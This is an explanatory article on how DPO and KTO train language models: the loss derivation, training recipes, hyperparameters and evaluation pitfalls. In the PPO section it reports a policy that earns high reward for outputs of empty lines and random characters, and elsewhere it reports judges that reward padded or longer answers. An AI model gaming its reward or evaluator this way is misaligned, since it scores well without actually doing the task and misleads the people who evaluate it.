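# Direct Preference Optimization and KTO: how they train language models and where they fall short

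## What problem was Direct Preference Optimization meant to solve?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgments about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to do what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) already did. RLHF had produced good chat models, but it was expensive and easy to get wrong. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a related method from 2024, uses single answers that someone has marked good or bad. Both methods adjust the probabilities that a model assigns to whole answers.

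### From next tokens to whole answers

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the part of the answer written so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $y_t$ for its token number $t$. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities, which makes the logarithm a sum:

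$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

$\pi$ denotes the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its probability is their product, 0.1, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30 (natural logarithms, here and below). Every token adds a number at or below zero, so a long response usually has a much lower log-probability than a short one, regardless of quality. For example, 200 tokens with probability 0.9 each have a total log-probability of about −21. This effect of length matters for any method that compares responses of different lengths.

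A pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer the question it is given. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example responses and training raises the log-probability of those responses token by token. SFT helps a lot, but it treats all deviations from the example alike. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) pointed out that the objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, and that it pushes the model to copy poor demonstrations as well as good ones.

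### Why compare answers, and what a comparison is worth

Judging which of two answers is better often takes less skill and time than writing an ideal one, and Rafailov and colleagues gave this as the reason the field had moved from demonstrations towards comparisons. A single ranking can also yield many comparisons. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made RLHF widely known, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Each is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, the response marked better (the chosen response) and the response marked worse (the rejected response).

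The labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so it would be a mistake to read each pair as a fact about which response is better. What one wants is a model of preference that allows for disagreement, and nearly everyone uses the one by Bradley and Terry, two statisticians who published it in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of response 1 beating response 2 depends on the gap between their scores:

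$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to both rewards changes no prediction, because only the difference matters. The model also assumes that a single score per response is enough, which rules out systematic cycles where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that real preferences do contain such cycles. RLHF and DPO both use the Bradley-Terry model despite this limitation.

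### Classical RLHF

After SFT, the developers sample two or more responses to each prompt and have labelers compare them. They then fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. It usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer. For each pair, with $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, training minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

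If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.31, compared with 1.31 if it scores the chosen response 1 point below. Over tens of thousands of pairs, the scores come to predict the labelers' choices, though far from perfectly. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues were right on about 72% of comparisons by the labelers whose data they were trained on, and about 70% of comparisons by other labelers.

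Next comes the policy. The aim is a high reward without straying far from where training began:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model taken after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses sampled from the policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. If the policy produces a response 20 times as often as the reference model does, the log-ratio is about 3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty on that response is 0.3 units of reward.

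Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason is more serious because a reward model is fit to a finite set of comparisons, and its scores can be badly wrong on text unlike anything in that set. Training a policy to raise its score can push it toward such text.

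Ordinary gradient descent cannot optimize this objective directly, because generating a response means picking discrete tokens. The standard solution is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, subtracts the KL penalty, and compares the result with a prediction from another network, the value function. It then takes small steps that raise the probability of tokens in responses that scored above the prediction and lower it for tokens in responses that scored below. Finally, it discards the samples, draws new ones, and repeats the process.

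Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) worked well enough that labelers preferred the outputs of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. In 2023, it was unclear who else could afford to train models this way or get the training to run.

### What made it hard in 2023

PPO needs memory for the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. In the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues, the policy, reward model and value function were all the same size. The reward model can be smaller, which avoids some of the burden. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, in part to save computation and in part because training a reward model at the full size could be unstable. PPO is also slow because the policy has to generate responses token by token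 throughout training, which SFT doesn't require.

PPO's settings were another difficulty. Rafailov and colleagues had to normalize rewards and tune PPO further to get good results from it in their experiments. They also tried a public dialogue model that others had trained with PPO, and found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat an untuned base model. They were proposing a rival method, which is a reason to discount these results a little, but the complaint was common. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, recalls that when the DPO paper came out in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most open models called "aligned" had only had SFT.

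*Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) describes a later example of PPO training going wrong. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy soon began to get high rewards for producing runs of empty lines, random characters and unfinished words, and its KL divergence rose sharply. Rescaling the rewards stabilized the training, but progress was then slow, and the finished model did not improve on the task. A model trained with DPO on the same preference pairs did improve. One small model in one narrow domain proves little about how well PPO works when experts use it, but in 2023 few people outside the large laboratories had that expertise.

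DPO keeps RLHF's preference pairs, Bradley-Terry model, reference model and KL-penalized objective. It removes the separate reward model, the value function and all sampling during training. The developer can then minimize a single loss, computed from the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, much as in SFT. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert judges that DPO's most important effect was to lower the barrier to experimenting with this stage of training.

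### Offline and on-policy data

Because DPO drops the sampling step, it learns from offline data, which are fixed before training starts. PPO trains on on-policy data, which are responses sampled from the current version of the model being trained. The reward model scores these responses, so a bad new habit can receive a low score in the next batch, provided the reward model recognizes it as bad. The human labels used to train the reward model mostly predate these responses. In the InstructGPT work, most of the comparisons were between responses from SFT models, with only some from models already being trained with PPO.

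The 2023 version of DPO trains entirely offline, on preference pairs collected beforehand. Rafailov and colleagues' recipe samples responses from the reference model, so the pairs initially resemble what the policy produces. As training changes the policy, it starts to produce responses that the data doesn't cover. Developers often reused public preference datasets whose responses came from another model, so the pairs didn't match the policy even at the start. Periodically sampling and labeling new pairs reduces this mismatch but brings back some of the work that DPO had removed.

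### How to tell whether the model got better

A task like "write a helpful reply" has no single correct answer, so researchers report win rates. They give the trained model and a baseline the same prompts and count how often a judge prefers the trained model's response. Human judges are slow and expensive, so since 2023 the judge has usually been another language model. The main support for this practice comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

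The same work documented how such judges fail. When the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases. They proposed asking twice, once in each order, and counting a win only if both verdicts match. Length was a harder problem. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and lengthened them by inserting a reworded copy of the list before the original, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude rated the padded version as better 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

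In the DPO paper, the wording of GPT-4's prompt changed which method it rated higher. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from a DPO model with summaries from a PPO model, and human raters preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54% when also asked which was more concise. The researchers attributed the discrepancy to GPT-4's tendency to favor longer and more repetitive summaries than people do, and used the second prompt for their main results.

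Length influences human judges too. In the 2020 summarization study, which used human judges, differences in length accounted for about a third of the largest feedback-trained model's advantage over its supervised counterpart. DPO often makes answers longer, so a raw win rate doesn't separate gains in quality from the effect of added length.

AlpacaEval, a popular automatic benchmark, showed how large the effect could be. It has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that telling the baseline model to be concise cut its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 22.9%. The same model scored 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

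Length-Controlled AlpacaEval corrects for answer length with a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from which model wrote the answer, how hard the instruction is, and the difference in length between the two answers. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the model would score if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Under this measure, the concise and verbose versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models in the comparison the gain was of borderline statistical significance.

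The correction is partial. Claude 2.1's length-controlled score could still rise from 18.2% to 30.3% when the model wrote more, a range hardly narrower than before. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar result for a model trained with a variant of DPO, whose length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length the instructions asked for.

The bias also differs from judge to judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five newer models 50 pairs of answers, in which one answer was the other expanded to nearly three times its length. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini 2.5 models leaned towards the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter one. One passage of the paper contradicts these figures, so they are best taken as rough. All five models also favored answers with markdown formatting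 over the same content in plain prose, four of them strongly, and correcting for length does not remove this formatting bias.

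## How is the DPO loss derived, and what does one training step do?

DPO starts from RLHF's KL-penalized objective. PPO approaches the maximum of that objective in many small steps, but the policy that maximizes it also has an exact formula, which Rafailov and colleagues took from earlier work. Their contribution was to solve the formula for the reward. This expresses the reward as a function of the policy, so the loss that trains a reward model can train the policy directly.

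### The optimal policy

Fix one prompt $x$ and write $h_\pi(x,y)$ for the log-ratio, $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Its average over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, so both parts of the objective fit under a single average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\beta\,h_\pi(x,y)\big]$$

Dividing by $\beta$ and changing the sign turns this into a minimization. Writing $r/\beta$ as $\log\exp(r/\beta)$ and collecting everything under one logarithm puts the reward in a denominator:

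$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the denominator. The trouble is that the values in the denominator don't sum to 1 over all responses, so they don't form a probability distribution. Dividing them by their total, which is called the partition function $Z(x)$, fixes that:

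$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The quantity to minimize is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and $\beta$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

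So the optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The table shows this calculation for an invented prompt with only three possible responses, with $\beta$ set to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ | Optimal probability | $\beta$ × log-ratio |
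|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.815 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.739 | 0.34 | 1.23 |

The fourth column sums to $Z = 2.15$. Answer C has the highest reward, but B is still the most likely answer under the optimal policy because the reference model gave C only a third of B's probability. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 weakens the penalty and raises C's probability to 66%.

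Summing over three answers is easy, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about $10^{470}$ different answers of 100 tokens, and $Z(x)$ sums over all of them and over answers of every other length. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation, which makes the formula hard to use directly.

### From the policy back to a reward

Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

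$$r(x,y)=\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Any reward function can therefore be rewritten in terms of its optimal policy. The first term needs only the log-probabilities of one response under two models, but the second contains the intractable sum again. The last column of the table shows the first term alone. In every row, it is 0.77 (the logarithm of 2.15) below the true reward.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and the two responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ therefore appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

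$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l)=\sigma\big(\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_w)-\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_l)\big)$$

Nobody knows $\pi^*$, because nobody knows the true reward. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and searches for the parameters $\theta$ that make the labelers' choices most probable. The negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset, is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-\beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

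This is the reward-model loss of classical RLHF, with $\beta$ times the log-ratio in place of the reward. This scaled log-ratio is the implicit reward of a response, and the difference in implicit rewards inside $\sigma$ is the margin.

The method is practical because the partition function $Z(x)$ cancels. If it had stayed in the loss, every training example would have needed a sum over all possible answers, or a noisy estimate of it from many samples. Without it, a pair requires only four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. The cancellation requires both responses to share a prompt. If a labeler preferred an answer to one question over an answer to another, the reward difference would still contain the two prompts' partition functions. The cancellation also works for full rankings of several answers to one prompt. Rafailov and colleagues derived a version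 of the loss for such rankings, though Lambert notes that practitioners use it far less.

The KL divergence doesn't appear in the final loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the constraint as implicit because it enters only through the reference model's probabilities. DPO therefore scores how much the policy's probabilities have changed from the reference model's, not the probabilities themselves. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a positive margin means the policy has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The chosen response can still be the less likely of the two.

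### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of preference pairs, 64 by default in Rafailov and colleagues' setup. The policy processes each prompt twice, once followed by the chosen response and once by the rejected one, to compute the log-probability of each response. The reference model does the same. Because the reference model never changes, developers can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset before training. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory use.

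The training program then computes the gradient, the direction in which the parameters should move. Write $m$ for the margin. The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so $m$ changes only through the policy's two log-probabilities, each multiplied by $\beta$. Putting these together:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

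Gradient descent moves the parameters the opposite way, which pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the weight of the pair. It equals the probability that the current implicit rewards assign to the wrong verdict, so pairs that the policy orders wrongly count for most. (Anyone checking the algebra in the appendix of the DPO paper will find the two responses swapped, which reverses the weight. The version in the main text is right.)

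Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the paper's default, and the reference model assigns the chosen response in a pair a log-probability of −120 and the rejected response −110. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0, and so is the margin. The loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693, and the weight is 0.5. Every pair starts with this loss and weight, even though the policy assigns the rejected response in this pair a much higher probability.

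Suppose after some training the policy's log-probabilities are −115 for the chosen response and −120 for the rejected one. The chosen log-ratio is now +5 and the rejected one −10, so the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −1.0 and the margin is 1.5. The loss has dropped to 0.201 and the weight to 0.18, about a third of its original value, so this pair now has less effect on the parameters. The table adds two other cases.

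| Case | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| After some training | +5 | −10 | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.18 |
| Pair ordered wrongly | −10 | +5 | −1.5 | 1.701 | 0.82 |
| Large margin | +10 | −40 | 5.0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The loss depends only on the margin, so it would also be 0.201 if the chosen log-ratio had fallen to −5 and the rejected one to −20.

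A log-ratio of −10 means that the whole response has become about 22,000 times less likely. In a 200-token response, a 5% drop in the probability of each token is enough to cause this. All the tokens in a response share one weight, so a training step lowers the probability of the sound sentences in a rejected answer along with the bad one.

$\beta$ determines how far the policy must move from the reference model before a pair has little effect on the gradient. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1.5 requires a gap of 15 between the two log-ratios. At 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, the same margin requires a gap of only 3, so the pair's weight shrinks while the policy is still close to the reference model.

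### Why the weight matters

Without the weight, the update would raise the log-probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected response with constant strength. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training could keep improving the objective indefinitely by making rejected responses ever less likely. Rafailov and colleagues tried this version, known as unlikelihood training, but left it out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons because its output was mostly meaningless. In the two samples they print, the model begins its summary of a Reddit post with a few relevant words and then repeats the word "when" dozens of times.

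The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they affect the gradient only through the weight. DPO therefore restrains the policy only by shrinking this weight as the margin grows. The weight never reaches zero, so the loss doesn't specify where the margin should stop growing.

With enough data, the margin stops growing at the right value. For this type of loss, the best possible prediction is the log-odds of the true preference, a standard result that Wills and colleagues restate. Suppose labelers would prefer one response to another 73% of the time, and the dataset contains both verdicts in that proportion. The loss is then lowest at a margin of about 1. But preference datasets usually contain only one verdict per pair, in which case the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows. Only the influence of other pairs or the end of training then limits the margin.

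The weight also does not depend on how strongly the labeler preferred the chosen answer. Lambert points out that DPO treats all preference pairs alike, so a pair in which the chosen answer is slightly better carries the same label as a pair in which the rejected answer is useless.

### Which rewards a policy can represent

DPO replaces a separate reward model with a formula built from two language models. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this formula doesn't rule out any reward functions, in the following sense.

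Two reward functions are called equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, so that $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for the three answers in the earlier example are equivalent to rewards of 10, 11 and 12. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences because $f(x)$ cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding $f(x)$ to every reward multiplies each term $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ and the sum of these terms by the same factor, $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, which cancels when each term is divided by the sum. Reward functions therefore fall into classes, and neither the preference data nor the RLHF objective distinguishes between members of the same class.

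Theorem 1 of the DPO paper states that every class contains a reward of the form $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for some policy $\pi$. The theorem assumes that $\beta$ is positive and that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. The proof uses the rearranged formula. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, from any reward leaves a reward of the required form, with the optimal policy as $\pi$.

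Each class also contains only one such reward. If there were two, differing by $f(x)$, one policy's probabilities would equal the other's multiplied by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$. Both sets of probabilities must sum to 1, so the factor must be 1 and $f(x)$ must be 0. In the example, this reward is in the last column of the table (−0.77, 0.23 and 1.23).

This is the basis for the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Lambert considers the point widely misunderstood, because DPO appears to train only a policy but also fits a reward model. The theorem covers all conceivable policies, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular neural network can represent the policy in question or that training will find it.

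### What the derivation assumes

The DPO derivation requires the Bradley-Terry model to describe the preferences. Wills and colleagues give an exact test of this: for any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds that A beats B, that B beats C, and that C beats A must sum to zero. Cyclic preferences fail this test, but so do many preferences that rank the responses consistently. Suppose labelers prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Both log-odds are 1, so under the model A must beat C with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time. If labelers actually prefer A to C 73% of the time, their ranking is still consistent, but no set of scores reproduces all three percentages. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the closest fit predicts about 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C, and 80% for A over C. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger model cannot remove this type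 of error. Classical RLHF has the same problem.

The derivation also requires that the policy can express the optimum. Setting $\pi$ equal to $\pi^*$ assumes that training can choose each response's probability freely. A network with a few billion parameters can't do this for $10^{470}$ possible answers, and changing the probability of one response changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that minimizing the loss instead selects, among the implicit rewards the network can express, the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The result therefore depends on which comparisons the developers collected, and in the paper's three-answer example, DPO lowers the probability of the best answer.

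RLHF needs a similar assumption, that its reward model can express the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods under unlimited data and perfect optimization. When the policy and the reward model are both expressive enough, RLHF and DPO reach the same optimum, and this is the case in which the two methods are said to be equivalent. If only the policy falls short, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and if only the reward model falls short, DPO does at least as well as RLHF.

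Finally, the data have to cover the responses that matter, because the loss constrains only the relative probabilities of responses that appear in preference pairs. In the three-answer example, suppose labelers compared A with B many times but never saw C. The optimal policy gives the answers 28%, 38% and 34%. A policy that gives them 4.2%, 5.8% and 90% has the same ratio between A and B, so its DPO loss is identical, even if C is a terrible answer.

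Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, formalize this as a condition called global coverage. It holds if no policy can make any response more than some fixed number of times as likely as the reference model does. In effect, the reference model must give every possible response a reasonable probability, which is a demanding requirement for a language model. They prove that without global coverage, DPO has no performance guarantee and the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model can be infinite. Online reinforcement learning needs the limit to hold only for policies near the reference model. It samples from the current policy, so it can measure the KL divergence and penalize it directly, and a policy that put 90% on answer C would incur that penalty. These are worst-case results, and a network's tendency to treat similar responses similarly may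 make up for some of the missing coverage in practice.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO also has a hidden assumption, that the optimal policy makes each preferred response more likely than the rejected one. They say DPO matches RLHF only when this is true, which requires a reference model that isn't too strongly biased the other way. The three-answer example violates this condition, since C has a higher reward than B but a lower probability under the optimal policy. The derivation is still valid in that example, because the implicit rewards of B and C differ by exactly 1, as the true rewards do, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the correct preference.

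Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF would also favor the worse response in such a case, as the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. They argue that DPO differs by pushing the margin wider than this trade-off requires. But if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and both verdicts appear in their true proportions, the same policy minimizes the DPO loss and maximizes the RLHF objective. The extra push comes from treating a single verdict as certain. Their condition is better read as a warning about the objective DPO and RLHF share, because even perfect training can leave the better response less likely than the worse one if the reference model is poor.

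## How is DPO used in practice?

DPO can only partly make up for a poor reference model, so developers normally run SFT first. They then build a set of preference pairs, train on it for one to three passes, and keep the best of several runs. Building the pairs takes most of the effort. Lambert thinks the choice between DPO and its many variants matters far less than the starting model and the data.

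### Building the pairs

The prompts often come from the SFT data, with some new ones added. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe this step for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published their data, code and weights. They used 200,000 prompts for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering. About 41,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 33,000 from UltraFeedback, an older preference dataset. Most of the others covered mathematics, programming, science, safety and precise instructions. They removed prompts that overlapped with their benchmarks, because training on test questions inflates a model's scores.

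People ranked the candidate answers for InstructGPT, but most open recipes since 2023 have used a strong language model as the judge. The recipe for Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's 2024 models built on Meta's Llama 3, is typical. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that several strong models answered 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen response, and a lower-scoring one became the rejected response. The judging cost about $10,000, or roughly four cents a prompt. A policy trained on such labels picks up the judge's biases, including any bias toward long answers.

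Developers then filter the pairs. Ettinger and colleagues discarded chosen answers in which the model claimed to come from another developer, but did not filter the rejected answers, since a flawed one may still provide a useful contrast. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a run that kept only pairs in which both sequences were under 2,048 tokens. Cutting longer answers short would have trained the model on incomplete text.

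### Choosing the settings

Practitioners freeze the SFT model as the reference and then mainly choose $\beta$, the learning rate (which scales each parameter update) and the number of epochs (passes through the data).

| Model | Learning rate | $\beta$ | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B (2024) | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.1 | 3 |
| Tülu 3 8B (2024) | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 5 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 70B (2024) | $2\times10^{-7}$ | 5 | 1 |
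| Olmo 3 7B Instruct (retrained in 2026) | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 5 | 1 |

The settings in the first row come from *OLMo* (2024), which took them from Tülu 2. Those in the last row come from *WildTrace* (2026), which repeated Olmo 3's DPO stage on eight GPUs.

*Tulu 3* (2024) uses a $\beta$ of 5, which isn't directly comparable to 0.1 in the standard loss because its length-normalized DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. For a 50-token response, a $\beta$ of 5 has the same effect as 0.1 in the standard loss. For a 200-token response, it has the same effect as 0.025, which lets the policy move further from the reference model.

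The best $\beta$ depends on the model and the data, so researchers usually try several values. For standard DPO, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports trying 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 on two 7-billion-parameter models. Its selected learning rates were between $1\times10^{-7}$ and $3\times10^{-7}$.

These rates are low even for fine-tuning. The first OLMo used a rate four times higher for SFT than for DPO, and in the *WildTrace* runs the SFT rate was 80 times higher. Lambert says people didn't find the right data and settings for DPO, especially the surprisingly low learning rates, until about the fall of 2023.

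The arithmetic of the loss explains much of this. With two 200-token responses and $\beta$ at 0.1, raising the probability of each chosen token by about 4% and lowering that of each rejected token by the same amount gives a margin of about 1.5. SFT must turn a text-continuation model into one that answers questions, whereas DPO needs only small changes spread over many tokens. A high learning rate can overshoot those changes within a few steps, and the loss on a pair that was labeled only once always pushes the margin up, so it can't correct the overshoot.

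AdamW, the usual optimizer, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. When the pairs' weights shrink during training, AdamW partly cancels the effect by scaling the smaller gradients back up. The learning rate therefore has more influence over how far the policy moves than one would expect from the DPO gradient formula.

Training for more epochs also moves the policy further from its starting point. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) used two epochs, while the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models were trained for one. Ettinger and colleagues found that stopping early mattered enough that they also tuned the number of pairs.

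### Watching a run

Standard DPO code logs the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses and the margin between them. At the first step, the loss should be 0.693 and the margin should be zero. Any other value suggests a bug, such as reference log-probabilities computed from differently formatted text. After that, the margin should grow on both the training pairs and held-out pairs. If the loss rises on the held-out pairs while it falls on the training pairs, the model is overfitting.

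The margin can widen even as both responses become less likely. Lambert shows this in a run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin widened while the log-probability of the chosen responses drifted down, so it is worth logging that log-probability separately. It is hard to tell from the curve alone how such a drop affects the finished model, so developers also compare checkpoints on benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues also read the answers to a set of test questions before choosing a checkpoint.

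### Memory and compute compared with PPO

DPO uses less memory than PPO because it doesn't need a value function or a separate reward model. Training with AdamW in the common mixed-precision setup takes about 16 bytes per parameter, for the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's running averages, while a frozen model takes about 2. For an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO therefore needs roughly 128 GB for the policy and 16 GB for the reference model, or 144 GB in total. PPO needs another 128 GB for the value function and 16 GB for the reward model if both are as large as the policy, which brings its total to 288 GB. Intermediate results add to both totals. By this rough count, storing the reference log-probabilities in advance saves only 16 of DPO's 144 GB, so Lambert's estimate that it halves peak memory looks too high for full training with AdamW.

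The larger saving is in compute, because DPO doesn't generate text during training. Olmo 3 offers a useful comparison, although its reinforcement learning used a relative of PPO without a value function. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, Ettinger and colleagues used 20 eight-GPU machines to generate responses and eight to train on them. A typical run took about 1,000 seconds per step, with 125 of those spent on training. Reinforcement learning for the first release took about five days, or some 27,000 GPU-hours if every machine ran throughout. A full sweep of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job, so no single job can have used more than about 1,150 GPU-hours. That figure excludes the compute used to generate the preference pairs, which a developer can generate once and reuse in many runs.

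### The recipes of 2023 and 2024

Zephyr, a chat model that Hugging Face released in October 2023, was the first popular model trained with DPO, and Tülu 2 followed that fall. Zephyr's preference data came from UltraFeedback, which Lambert describes as the first prominent open preference dataset labeled by a model. In 2024, Meta used DPO for Llama 3 Instruct and Nvidia used it for Nemotron 4 340B, so its use was no longer limited to groups that lacked the resources for PPO.

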